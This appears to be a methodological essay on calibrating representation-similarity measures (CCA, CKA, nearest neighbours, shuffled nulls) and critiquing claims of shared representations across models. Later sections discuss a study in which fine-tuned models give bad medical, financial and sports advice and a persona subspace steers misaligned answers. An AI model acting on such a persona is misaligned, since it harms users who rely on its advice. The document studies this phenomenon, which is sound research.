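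Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly. It then repeats the search among sums that are uncorrelated with those already found. The resulting canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the two column spaces. They stay the same under any invertible linear map of either network's activations. A popular variant, SVCCA, runs CCA on the top principal components of each table and averages the correlations.

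Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the dot products between pairs of inputs in the two networks. Its linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It does not change if we rotate or uniformly rescale either network's activations. Written in terms of principal components, CKA is a sum of squared cosines in sample space, weighted by variance. If each network's activations varied equally in k dimensions, it would equal the overlap score between the two k-dimensional subspaces of sample space.

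For each input, mutual nearest neighbours finds the k other inputs whose activations are closest to its own in each network, and calculates the fraction that appears in both lists. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs. It depends on which inputs are close together, but not on how close they are.

### Similarity between unrelated data

Canonical correlations do not change under invertible linear maps, and such a map can give any activations equal variance in every direction. As Johnstone explains, the distribution of these correlations for two independent, normally distributed sets of activations therefore does not depend on the covariance of either set. The uniform null is too easy to reject in activation space, but it is exactly right for CCA in sample space.

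Subtracting the mean over n inputs leaves n − 1 dimensions. With 1,000 inputs and 200 components from each network, the law of random principal angles gives a largest correlation of √(4 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8. Johnstone's approximation gives this largest correlation a median of 0.794 and a 95th percentile of 0.804. The average of all 200 correlations would be about 0.39.

Using every coordinate makes the problem worse because it can force correlations to equal 1 whatever the data. If two networks of width 768 are compared on 1,000 inputs, their column spaces must share at least 768 + 768 − 1,000 = 536 dimensions. Bykhovskaya and Gorin point out in *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) that this many correlations equal exactly 1. Subtracting the mean raises the number to 537. *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) notes that all the correlations equal 1 if one network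 has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs.

CKA also has a positive chance level. Gröger and colleagues derive it from the cross-covariance matrix XᵀY/(n − 1), which has dₓd_y entries. If the two sets of activations are independent white noise with unit variance, each entry averages zero but has an expected square of 1/(n − 1). The expected sum of squares is therefore

dₓd_y / (n − 1)

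For two networks of width 768 compared on 1,000 inputs, the numerator of CKA is 590. Dividing by the denominator gives a score of about 0.43. For mutual nearest neighbours, the expected score is k/(n − 1), which does not depend on width.

The following values are for independent white noise with 1,000 inputs and ten neighbours.

| Width of both networks | Largest canonical correlation | Mean canonical correlation | CKA | Mutual nearest neighbours |
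|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 768 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Real activations are not white, and for linear CKA this lowers the chance level. If we average the score over every possible way of pairing the rows, the result is exactly

√(rₓr_y) / (n − 1)

where rₓ and r_y are the participation ratios of the two networks, computed from the same n centred inputs. Two networks with participation ratios of 30 would have a chance level of 0.03 with 1,000 inputs, however wide they are. Anisotropy therefore has opposite effects in the two settings. It raises the overlap between unrelated directions in one activation space, but lowers the CKA between unrelated networks. Width inflates CKA only to the extent that wider networks also have more effective dimensions.

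Inflation also affects networks that really are similar. Suppose two networks each have equal variance in every direction and would have a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs. With 1,000 inputs, their CKA would be about 0.58 at a width of 768 and 0.85 at a width of 4,096. Gröger and colleagues prove that in such a case CKA approaches 1 as width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed.

Even when a strong canonical correlation is real, CCA can also estimate the shared directions inaccurately. Bykhovskaya and Gorin show that when both widths are comparable to the number of inputs, the estimated canonical variables lie on a cone around the true ones instead of converging to them. The cone narrows only as the number of inputs per dimension grows.

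### Shuffling the pairing

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level with a pairing permutation, the shuffle of Y's rows described earlier. They pool the observed score with the K shuffled scores and take a high percentile of the pool, usually the 95th, as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if this is negative. A perfect score stays at 1. In the white-noise example above, the correction would bring both 0.58 and 0.85 back to approximately 0.25.

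They tested the method on artificial data with 128 to 4,096 samples and 128 to 2,048 dimensions, including data with heavy tails. When the two datasets were independent, raw CKA rose with the ratio of dimensions to samples, while the calibrated score stayed at zero. The false positive rate stayed at or below the intended 5%. In another experiment, they added noise to a shared signal until it was undetectable. Raw scores remained around 0.4 to 0.6, but calibrated scores fell almost to zero.

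They also compared image models from the same family, which had different widths but the same training data and objective. Every comparison used 1,024 images, and the threshold τ rose with the combined width of the two models (correlation 0.88), so the size of the correction varies between real networks.

Debiased CKA is an alternative to shuffling when the measure is CKA. Much of CKA's chance level comes from the dot product of each input with itself, which is always positive in both networks. Debiased CKA corrects for these terms, and its results closely matched the calibrated scores. Shuffling, however, also works for measures that have no such formula. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. As with shuffled labels, inputs that come in groups need a restricted shuffle.

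### Searching for the best pair of layers

Researchers often do not know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. A network with 32 layers and one with 24 have 768 pairs. If all the layers were unrelated, about 38 pairs would still pass a 5% threshold. If the scores were also independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about three standard deviations above their mean. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the highest score is inflated by less than this, but the inflation still grows with depth. Deeper networks also tend to be wider, which raises every score.

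The solution is to calibrate the maximum itself:

1. Shuffle the inputs once and apply the same new order to every layer of the second network.
2. Recompute the scores for all pairs of layers and record the highest.
3. Repeat this many times and use the recorded maxima as the null distribution.

Applying the same shuffled order to all the layers preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, so the null search has as many effectively independent chances of finding a high score as the real one. Gröger and colleagues checked this with artificial networks of 2 to 128 layers that had nothing in common. The highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers. It still rose when they calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, but not when they calibrated the maximum itself.

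### The Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learned from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Part of their evidence was that better-performing language models had representations more similar to those of vision models. More capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, which could inflate the similarity scores and account for some of this trend.

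Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 image-text pairs, 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 model pairs). They took the maximum over layers, as the original study did, and calibrated it with 500 shuffles. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models.

| Measure | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
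| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

(The Procrustes figures come from a subset of 48 pairs of models.)

The trend in nearest neighbours changed little after calibration, while the trends in the other measures weakened or disappeared. Debiased CKA has no width-related chance level to remove, so its raw correlation of 0.65 probably came largely from the search over layers. Linear CKA kept a correlation of 0.45, which is weaker evidence for convergence than it gave before calibration.

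All 204 pairs were significant under both linear CKA and nearest neighbours, most with p ≈ 0.002, the smallest value that 500 shuffles allow. So the models' representations are related in every pair. The dispute is about whether the relation strengthens as models improve, which the p-values cannot show.

Gröger and colleagues also varied the width of the Gaussian kernel. A very narrow kernel makes CKA sensitive to the exact distances between close inputs, and with the narrowest one, the similarity between most pairs of models was indistinguishable from chance. They concluded that networks are becoming more similar in which inputs they place near each other, but not in the distances between those neighbours. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which is weaker than the Platonic one because networks with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours. Comparisons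 between video and language models showed a similar pattern.

### Whether the agreement is only local

Nearest-neighbour measures are local and don't depend on the sizes of distances, whereas CKA is global and does. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences, using the same 204 pairs of models and the same calibration of the maximum. Its global measure uses minimum spanning trees, which connect all n inputs with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length. The score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share. After random shuffling, the expected score is 2/n, or about 0.002 for 1,024 inputs.

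All 204 pairs were significant on this measure. Its scores rose with model capability and had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the nearest-neighbour scores. You et al. conclude that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. However, the "local" and "global" measures overlap, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree's links, so some of the correlation follows from how the tree is built.

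You and colleagues then gave a shared link less weight if its length differed between the two networks, after rescaling distances in each network. At the most tolerant setting, where a 10% difference in length removes 9% of the weight, the nearest-neighbour score kept 85.6% of its original value. It kept 39.2% at a setting where the same difference removes about 61% of the weight, and 5.8% at the next, where it removes nearly all of it. The spanning-tree score fell almost identically. Any stricter requirement would lower the scores, so the decline alone is weak evidence about convergence. More relevantly, the trend with capability also flattened for both measures as the requirement became stricter. This supports the distinction between neighbours and distances, but leaves less reason to limit the claim of agreement to small neighbourhoods.

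### A check on output distributions

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* applied the calibration to ten language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It used 200 sentence beginnings, with 200 shuffles for each pair of models. The chance level for CKA between middle layers was 0.316. If this is the average of the shuffled scores, it corresponds to a participation ratio of about 63. Raw CKA rose from 0.35 to 0.73 with model size, and calibration removed about a quarter of the alignment overall.

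The reported numbers are not enough to support Picozzi's claim that inflation explains the rise. If the chance level were 0.316 at every size, calibrated scores would rise from about 0.05 to 0.61, more steeply than the raw scores. Inflation could explain the rise only if the chance level increased greatly with size, and the paper reports only one chance level.

Picozzi's preferred measure compares two models by their next-word distributions. It calculates the distance between each model's distributions for every pair of contexts, then computes the rank correlation of these distances between the two models. The chance level was 0.001, and calibration lowered the average agreement only from 0.879 to 0.869. This is strong evidence that the models distinguish contexts in similar ways, but the measure cannot identify a shared direction in their activations because it does not use them.

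### What the shuffled null leaves open

Rejecting the shuffled null means that knowing which rows belong to the same input helps to predict one network's activations from the other's. Networks that process the same inputs can easily pass this test. Both networks' activations are likely to vary with simple properties of the input, such as text length or image brightness, whether or not the networks have learned anything in common.

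Even untrained networks can pass the test. Suppose the inputs vary equally in 50 dimensions and two unrelated random linear maps each turn them into 768 coordinates. Random maps roughly preserve the dot products between inputs, so the expected CKA is about 768/(768 + 50) = 0.94. With 1,000 inputs, the shuffled null would average less than 0.05. By contrast, Gröger and colleagues report that calibrated CKA stayed at zero for unrelated random networks with shared Gaussian inputs. For linear maps, that can happen only if the inputs vary in many more dimensions than the networks have.

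Murphy and Brostow provide stricter baselines. They compared 23 language models by assigning each word a vector, the direction in a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. To compute it, they traced each word's output weights back through the later layers. In late layers, these vectors had a debiased CKA of 0.78 between model families, compared with 0.002 after shuffling the words. The output weights alone reached 0.64. In ten models, vectors traced back through randomly reinitialised layers still reached 0.57. A test of whether the trained layers contribute to the agreement should therefore compare 0.78 with 0.57 or 0.64, not with 0.002.

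Researchers can also remove known surface similarities statistically. Murphy and Brostow's 0.78 fell to 0.72 after they removed what word co-occurrence and standard word embeddings could explain. Picozzi used factual questions that shared templates to compare an average of the models' output geometries with sentence meaning. The correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.23 when the effect of surface form was removed. Freely shuffling the pairing cannot separate the contribution of surface similarity from the rest, and neither can shuffling labels.

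A high CKA score also doesn't show whether the networks share any particular direction. Suppose that text length accounts for 80% of the variance in both networks, and that the remaining 20% is spread evenly over 100 dimensions that are unrelated between the networks. Because CKA weights each dimension by its variance, it would exceed 0.99 with unlimited inputs, even though a concept represented in those 100 dimensions would not be shared.

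### Fitting a map and testing it on new inputs

To test a particular direction, researchers can fit a map from one network's activations to the other's, send the direction through it, and compare the result with the corresponding direction in the second network. However, the map can overfit. A least-squares map from 768 coordinates, fitted to 1,000 inputs, will explain about 768/999 = 77% of the variance in unrelated activations on those inputs. If the first network has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, the fit on those inputs will generally be perfect. On new inputs, a map fitted to unrelated activations has no predictive value.

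*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) fitted maps with up to 4.2 million parameters (2,048 × 2,048) using only 128 inputs, so a good fit on those inputs would not have been evidence of a shared space. The paper therefore tested the maps on 32 held-out inputs, checking whether each landed closest to its own counterpart in the second model. Between 70% and 97% did, depending on the pair of models, compared with 3.1% expected by chance. This shows that the maps generalise, although picking the right input out of 32 does not require a very accurate map.

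Restricting the map to a rotation reduces overfitting but does not prevent it. When Murphy and Brostow shuffled the words before fitting, the best rotation still achieved a similarity of 0.40, compared with 0.77 for the correct pairing. They therefore fitted rotations on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others that shared no word stems with the first set. Otherwise, a map could succeed on "running" because it had been fitted on "run".

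In a causal test, they rotated a held-out word's vector from one language model into another, added it to the second model's activations, and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. They compared these changes with those caused by the second model's own vector for the same word. The rank correlation was 0.78 in middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. Rotations fitted to shuffled words gave correlations that were zero or slightly negative. Unrestricted linear maps did somewhat better than rotations, at 0.85 and 0.78, so a rotation captures most but not all of the relation.

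A prediction can score well on held-out items just by capturing what all the items have in common. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) predicted how word representations shift in one model from how they shift in another, and tested the predictions on held-out words. It subtracted the average shift before comparing directions, because a prediction that every word shifts in the same way could otherwise have scored well.

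A fitted map can also work when a comparison of arrangements detects no similarity. In Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text, Murphy and Brostow averaged the activations of image patches for each captioned word. The arrangement of these averages correlated at only 0.07 with the arrangement in language models, below the shuffled null's 99th percentile of 0.12. Yet in 41% of tests, steering vectors sent through a map fitted to the same activations changed the object that Qwen3-VL reported.

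Murphy and Brostow tested how specific such a map is, using image classifiers that had never processed text. They fitted each rotation on class names that excluded the test classes and their close relatives. Adding a rotated word vector from a language model raised the matching class's score by 3.10 nats relative to other classes, which multiplies the odds by about 20. Rotations fitted to shuffled names raised it by 0.06 nats, and the classifier's own vector raised it by 13.5. About two thirds of the rotated vector's effect also appeared in closely related classes. The intended class gained more than all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. The rotation therefore carried the general category between networks much more reliably than the individual class.

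## Sharing produced by how the directions were built

Two sets of directions can overlap for real but uninteresting reasons, such as when the researcher used the same control prompts for both or compared two models that started as copies of each other. Random directions lack these connections, so such an overlap can be significant even against a null with the right covariance.

### A shared control group

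Suppose a researcher finds a direction for rudeness by subtracting the mean activation of neutral prompts from the mean for rude prompts, and a direction for formality by subtracting the same neutral mean from the mean for formal prompts. Any sampling error in the neutral mean shifts both directions the same way and makes them more alike.

To see how much, suppose there is nothing to find. Two concept groups of n examples each and a control group of mn examples all come from one distribution with covariance Σ. Each concept mean then has a sampling covariance of Σ/n, and the control mean has Σ/(mn). The control mean is all that the two differences have in common, so the covariance between them is Σ/(mn). Each difference on its own has covariance Σ/n + Σ/(mn). Dividing one by the other gives

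expected cosine ≈ (1/m) / (1 + 1/m) = 1/(m + 1)

With equal groups, pure noise produces a cosine of about 0.5. A control group ten times larger lowers it to 0.09.

In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.5 is 32 standard deviations from zero under the uniform null. A covariance-matched null helps only a little. In the earlier space with twenty strong directions, cosines under this null have a standard deviation of 0.18, and more than 80% of pure-noise comparisons with a shared control would still be significant at the 5% level.

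The effect shrinks as the concepts' signal gets stronger. If the true directions are perpendicular and κ is the signal strength from Varshney's formula, the expected cosine is 1/(m(κ + 1) + 1). For Varshney's 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, κ was at least 180, so a shared control of equal size would add less than 0.01 to the cosine. With κ = 2, it would add 0.25.

The simplest fix is to draw a separate control sample for each contrast, or to split one control sample in two. If that leaves too few examples, the researcher can use a joint permutation, which pools all three groups, shuffles them once, and computes both differences with the same shuffled control group. The null cosines then centre on 1/(m + 1). Shuffling the labels separately for each contrast does not work, because a control example can then count as a control in one contrast and as a concept example in the other, so the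 null centres on zero.

A related problem remains even with unlimited data. Suppose the mean activations for French, German and English prompts form an equilateral triangle. The directions from English to French and from English to German are then 60° apart and have a cosine of 0.5, because they share a component that leads away from English. Contrasting French with English and German with Spanish avoids this, and the cosine falls to zero if all four means are equally far apart.

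### Shared examples, means and prompts

Overlapping datasets have the same effect as a shared control. If a fraction f of the examples appears in both datasets with the same labels, sampling noise alone gives a cosine of f between the two directions. Subtracting the mean of all groups from each group has the opposite effect, because the resulting vectors must add up to zero and so point away from one another.

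| How the researcher built the two directions | Cosine expected from noise alone | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same control group, m times the size of each concept group | 1/(m + 1) | 0.33 for m = 2 |
| A fraction f of all examples in common | f | 0.30 for 30% |
| Each of g groups minus the average of all g | −1/(g − 1) | −0.50 for g = 3 |

Overlap scores use squared cosines, so the negative value in the last row would also look like sharing. Removing duplicates and splitting the examples before extraction prevents the effect of examples that appear in both datasets. If the researcher has to keep these examples, a permutation should give each one the same shuffled label in both datasets.

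Two directions can both contain part of the common mean even when each is a difference between classes. Suppose that activations in one class are 5% longer than in the other, perhaps because the prompts differ in length, and that the common mean is ten times as long as the concept difference. The subtraction then leaves 5% of the common mean, which is half as long as the concept difference. Two unrelated contrasts with this flaw would have a cosine of 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. Shuffling the labels does not reproduce the effect, because it equalises the average lengths of the classes. Projecting the common mean out of both directions and comparing them again can show how much of the similarity it explains.

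Prompts can add a shared component in the same way. If wording common to both contrasts accounts for 30% of the squared length of each direction, and the rest is unrelated, the cosine between the directions is 0.3 whatever the concepts are. Nadaf's first style comparison had this problem because it used a single pair of formal and casual instructions in every domain, which made the style subspaces nearly one-dimensional and nearly identical. The later version used twelve pairs, covering contrasts such as terse against florid.

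The persona prompts still share a sentence frame, since each describes "a writer who gives" some kind of guidance and only the descriptor changes. The response was the same under both framings, but the model processed it with the system prompt in context, so the prompt's wording can affect the activations. If the same descriptors recur in medicine and in code, some of the overlap between those domains comes from the repeated words. Using different frames and descriptors in each domain would test this.

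### Models with a common ancestor

Models fine-tuned from the same starting model inherit most of their weights from it. If fine-tuning changes two such models' weight vectors by 5% of their length in unrelated directions, the vectors still have a cosine similarity of 0.998. This similarity comes from the shared starting weights, so it is not evidence that training leads networks to the same solution.

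In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed the weights of more than 1,200 models and concluded that networks with the same architecture converge on common low-dimensional subspaces regardless of initialisation, task or domain. However, most of those models were derived from a few base models.

| Collection | Ancestry |
|---|---|
| 500 adapters for Mistral-7B | One base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 |
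| About 500 vision transformers | Largely derivatives of one pretrained checkpoint, judging by their names |
| About 50 Llama-3-8B models | Fine-tunes of Llama 3 |
| 177 GPT-2 models | Described as fine-tunes |
| 8 Flan-T5 models | Fine-tunes of one base model |
| 20 StyleGAN2 image generators | Mostly trained from scratch |
| 9 ResNet-50 image classifiers | Trained from scratch |
| 20 generators of 3D shapes | Trained from scratch |

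An adapter is a small, low-rank set of weight changes trained while the base model stays frozen. Models within a collection can be more closely related than the table shows. For example, more than half of the GPT-2 checkpoints the paper lists belong to one uploader's series.

Kaushik and colleagues subtract a mean before looking for common directions, but this does not remove the base model that the models descend from. In the simplest version of their method, the mean is a single vector, averaged over the models and over one axis of the weight matrix. The rest of the base model's matrix stays in the data, repeated in every descendant, and the leading directions will fit it. If they decompose both axes, the mean is the average of all the models' matrices, which is close to the base model's matrix. The method adds this average back when it reconstructs a model. In both cases, every reconstruction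 includes much of the base model.

Adapters do not contain the base weights, so the 500 Mistral adapters avoid this problem. But they all modify the same frozen network, and what they have in common may depend on that network. Kaushik and colleagues also note that different pairs of adapter matrices can produce the same weight change, so their analysis describes the stored matrices rather than the weight change.

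The paper's baselines do not control for shared ancestry among the models. One is the spectrum expected if every model learned independent directions, and related models would easily show more sharing than that. Another reconstructs the adapters from the directions that remain after removing the leading ones. This reconstruction is much worse than one from the leading directions, but the remaining directions capture less variance by construction in any collection.

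To support a claim of universality, a researcher needs to fit the common directions to models descended from one base model, then use them to reconstruct descendants of another base model with the same architecture but a different random initialisation. When all the models descend from the same base model, the researcher should first compare the reconstructions with the average model alone, without any common directions. Kaushik and colleagues report that five unseen vision transformers had an accuracy of 87.8% after reconstruction from 16 directions, down from 91.3%. If the average model's accuracy were close to 87.8%, the 16 directions would have contributed little.

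The networks trained from scratch provide better evidence, but for a narrower claim. For ResNet-50, Kaushik and colleagues left out the target model, found common directions in the others, and kept enough of them to explain 80% of the variance. Models reconstructed from these directions averaged 77.9% accuracy over five datasets, compared with 81.0% for the originals. Kaushik and colleagues treated each small grid of convolution weights as a separate vector. A 3×3 grid gives a nine-dimensional space, so the result concerns which spatial patterns are common within such grids, not how the network combines its channels. Most of ResNet-50's convolution layers have 1×1 grids, which give a one-dimensional space where any basis reconstructs the weights exactly. A fixed set of smooth 3×3 patterns, chosen without any trained network, would be a suitable baseline.

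The StyleGAN2 test also used 3×3 grids. The 3D generators did not use them, but their reconstructions were less accurate. The average distance between the reconstructions and the true shapes rose from 0.051 to 0.087, even though the common directions explained 95% of the variance.

Comparing models with a common ancestor can still be informative if the null models share that ancestor. Nadaf compared the activation changes in three fine-tunes of one model. One had learned to give bad medical advice, another risky financial advice and the third dangerous sports advice. After Nadaf removed a component common to all three changes, their similarity averaged 0.90. The uniform level was 0.014, but random adapters put through the same calculation reached 0.11, so Nadaf used 0.11 as the null.

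Adapters trained on harmless data would be a stricter null, since any fine-tuning may change a model in some of the same ways. In another of Nadaf's experiments, fine-tuning on bad advice from four domains raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 nats on average. Fine-tuning on a matched harmless mixture raised it by 115.2 nats, so only the 13-nat difference is specific to bad advice.

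### Matched comparison concepts

Listing every artefact of a procedure in advance is difficult, so a researcher can run the whole procedure on other concepts for which nobody claims special sharing. These comparison concepts should match the concept under study in prompt format, number of examples, control group and number of directions. Their overlaps include the effects of anisotropy and of building the directions the same way, so the researcher does not need to model either effect.

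Nadaf's persona study is a good example because it includes two comparison concepts, style and topic. For each concept in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), Nadaf recorded the activation differences for twelve prompt pairs at 24 layers, then extracted four directions from the resulting 288 vectors. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so these vectors contain far less information than 288 independent vectors would. The overlaps below are averages over the six pairs of domains.

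| Contrast | Overlap across domains | Multiple of the uniform null | Equivalent number of common directions, out of four | Typical angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.801 | 1,025 | 3.2 | 25° |
| Persona | 0.513 | 657 | 2.1 | 45° |
| Topic | 0.455 | 582 | 1.8 | 50° |

The persona overlaps were consistent, ranging from 0.479 between medicine and code to 0.545 between finance and sports. The persona result was 657 times chance, but the same procedure gave 582 times chance for topic and 1,025 times for style, so a multiple this large is normal for this procedure.

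Nadaf also compared the contrasts with a label permutation test, which pools the four persona subspaces with the four from another contrast, randomly reassigns the labels "persona" and "style" (or "topic"), and recomputes the difference in overlap. The p-value for persona overlapping more than style was 0.9885, which is so close to 1 that the same test in the other direction would show significantly more overlap for style.

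Against topic, the p-value was 0.0017. This cannot be exact, because eight subspaces can be divided into two labelled groups of four in only 70 ways, including the true division, so p cannot be below 1/70 (0.014). A low p-value is also little evidence that the difference is large. Relabelling mixes persona and topic subspaces, which makes the two groups more alike. If all persona pairs overlapped equally and all topic pairs overlapped slightly less, the true division would give the largest difference of all 70, however small that difference was. The result shows that persona subspaces overlap more consistently than topic subspaces, but the excess overlap is only 0.058.

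Two comparison concepts are also too few to show how much the overlaps vary. With nineteen, a researcher could rank persona's overlap among all twenty and obtain a p-value as low as 0.05. The comparison concepts closest to persona would be other traits of the writer, put in the same sentence frame, such as cheerful versus solemn or experienced versus inexperienced.

### Whether containment answers the objection

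Nadaf replies that style is a poor reference because formal and casual language differ in much the same way in every domain. Nadaf prefers to test containment, meaning whether the persona directions lie inside the style directions. For each contrast, Nadaf combined the four subspaces and kept the eight leading directions, called the core. The persona core's overlap was 0.182 with the style core and 0.097 with the topic core. Nadaf had decided in advance to call persona distinct if containment was below 0.30 and persona's overlap across domains was more than twice its containment. Both conditions held for style, since persona's overlap across domains was 0.513, or 2.8 times its containment.

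The objection to raw overlap is sound, and it also applies to persona. "Reckless" may differ from "careful" in much the same way in every domain, just as "formal" differs from "casual". High overlap across domains would then be as unsurprising for persona as it is for style. Containment cannot settle this, because it measures whether persona and style differ, not whether persona is unusually consistent across domains.

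It also leaves open whether the consistent part of persona is style. An overlap of 0.513 is equivalent to about two shared directions out of four. Suppose two persona directions are common to all the domains and lie entirely inside the style core, while the other six directions in the persona core are each specific to a single domain and unrelated to style. Everything the domains share would then be style. But containment would be only 2/8, or 0.25, and the overlap of 0.513 is just over twice that, so persona would still pass both of Nadaf's conditions.

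The observed containment of 0.182 is equivalent to about 1.5 directions, and Nadaf reports that only the first one or two of the eight cosines are appreciable. These results are compatible with most of the common part being style. They are also compatible with a much less damaging explanation, in which the overlap of 0.513 comes from four partially aligned directions and the style-related directions are specific to single domains. A direct test would be to remove the style core from each persona subspace and measure the overlap across domains again. If the overlap stayed near 0.5, style could not explain it.

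Permuting the labels does not help either, because any two contrasts that differ consistently would produce a low p-value. Mixing the labels puts persona and style directions in both cores, so the cores overlap heavily. The p-values for containment were 0.0149 for style and 0.0089 for topic, which Nadaf treats as the lowest the test can give.

Nadaf also reports that the persona core captures 89% to 94% of each domain's subspace, and gives 0.00078 as the null value for this measure. That null is far too low, because the core is built from the same four subspaces. Together they contain sixteen directions, and the best eight must capture at least half of the total, so the average would be 50% even if the four subspaces were perpendicular to one another.

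The difference between 0.513 and 0.182 counts in Nadaf's favour. If the procedure pushed every contrast towards the same high-variance directions, persona would overlap with style about as much as with itself. The comparison is not quite fair, because the first number describes four-dimensional subspaces and the second describes eight-dimensional cores, which contain more directions specific to one domain. A fairer comparison would use the overlap between persona in one domain and style in another, with four directions each. If that were also well below 0.513, anisotropy alone could not explain the persona result. The current evidence supports a persona subspace that is partly consistent across domains and mostly different from the measured style subspace. It does not show that persona is more widely shared than other concepts.

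### Testing whether both sides use the subspace

Even if an overlap passes all these comparisons, the network may use the common subspace for only one of the tasks, or for both in incompatible ways, and only interventions can test for these possibilities.

In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) compared subspaces in a small transformer that learned arithmetic in two artificial languages. The languages had no tokens in common, but both described addition modulo 113, where numbers return to 0 after 112. For each language, they averaged the final activations for each answer and extracted the eight directions along which these averages varied most. The average cosine between the two subspaces was 0.944, compared with 0.211 for random subspaces of the 128-dimensional residual stream.

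They then removed a subspace from the activations while the model solved problems in one language, keeping the mean activation unchanged. They did this for four different subspaces. The table shows the drop in accuracy, averaged over 20 models, where 1 would be a drop from perfect accuracy to zero. The last column comes from models that had also learned to report the larger of two numbers.

| Subspace removed | Purpose | Addition only | Addition and maximum |
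|---|---|---|---|
| Own language | Positive control | 0.992 | 0.984 |
| Other language | Test of shared use | 0.989 | 0.979 |
| Same language, independently trained model | Control for directions from any model that solves the task | 0.001 | 0.229 |
| Random | Control for removing eight dimensions | 0.001 | 0.234 |

The own-language result shows that the intervention can destroy performance when it removes directions the model depends on. The other-language result is almost the same, so performance in each language depends on the subspace found from the other. The controls matter most in the last column, where removing any eight dimensions reduced accuracy by about 0.23. Without the controls, a researcher could mistake that drop for evidence of sharing.

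The independent-model control adds little to the random one, because separately trained networks do not share a coordinate system. The average cosine between subspaces from different models was 0.216, almost exactly the random level. A random eight-dimensional subspace contains only 8/128, or 6%, of the variance on average, so a stricter control would match the amount of variance removed, as Shao and colleagues did.

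In the addition-only models, both languages depended on the same eight-dimensional subspace, but the numbers were arranged differently within it for each language. The activations for a given answer had an average cosine of 0.015 between the two languages. When Riemenschneider and Frank used one language's output weights to interpret activations from the other, they recovered the right answer 1.1% of the time, close to the 0.9% expected by chance.

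Addition modulo 113 doesn't force the two languages to agree on which direction stands for which number. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant and shifting the result keeps all the addition facts true, and there are 12,656 relabellings of this kind. Finding the larger of two numbers depends on their order, so only the original labelling works. In models that learned both tasks, the cosine between matching answers rose to 0.843. Subtraction fixes only the label for zero, because any number minus itself is zero. In models that learned only subtraction, the cosine was 0.907 for zero and about zero for the other answers.

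Removing a subspace cannot detect these differences, since accuracy collapsed in every case, but testing transfer between languages can. Riemenschneider and Frank trained a classifier to recognise a particular answer in one language and tested it in the other, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. They updated the transformer together with the classifier, but a classifier trained on a frozen transformer gave the same pattern.

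| Training task | Recognising zero | Recognising one |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 49% | 49% |
| Subtraction | 85% | 49% |
| Addition and maximum | 78% | 77% |

In the persona study, Nadaf not only removed the persona subspace during fine-tuning but also added it to the original model. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4% as more was added, while a random vector of the same length had no effect. The persona directions had an average cosine of 0.565 with a direction for the model's usual assistant character, so removing them might simply have disrupted that character. Nadaf therefore made them perpendicular to the assistant direction and repeated the removal, which still reduced misalignment to 0%.

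These results show that the persona subspace affects behaviour, but they do not fully establish that it is shared. Nadaf measured overlap on subspaces pooled over 24 layers but intervened on separate subspaces at three layers. The random subspace in the removal experiment matched the real one only in number of dimensions, and Nadaf acknowledges that no control removed an equal share of the activation. The counterpart of the other-language condition would be to extract the persona directions from sports prompts alone and remove them while fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The effect could then be compared with the effects of removing the medical directions and of removing style directions of equal variance.
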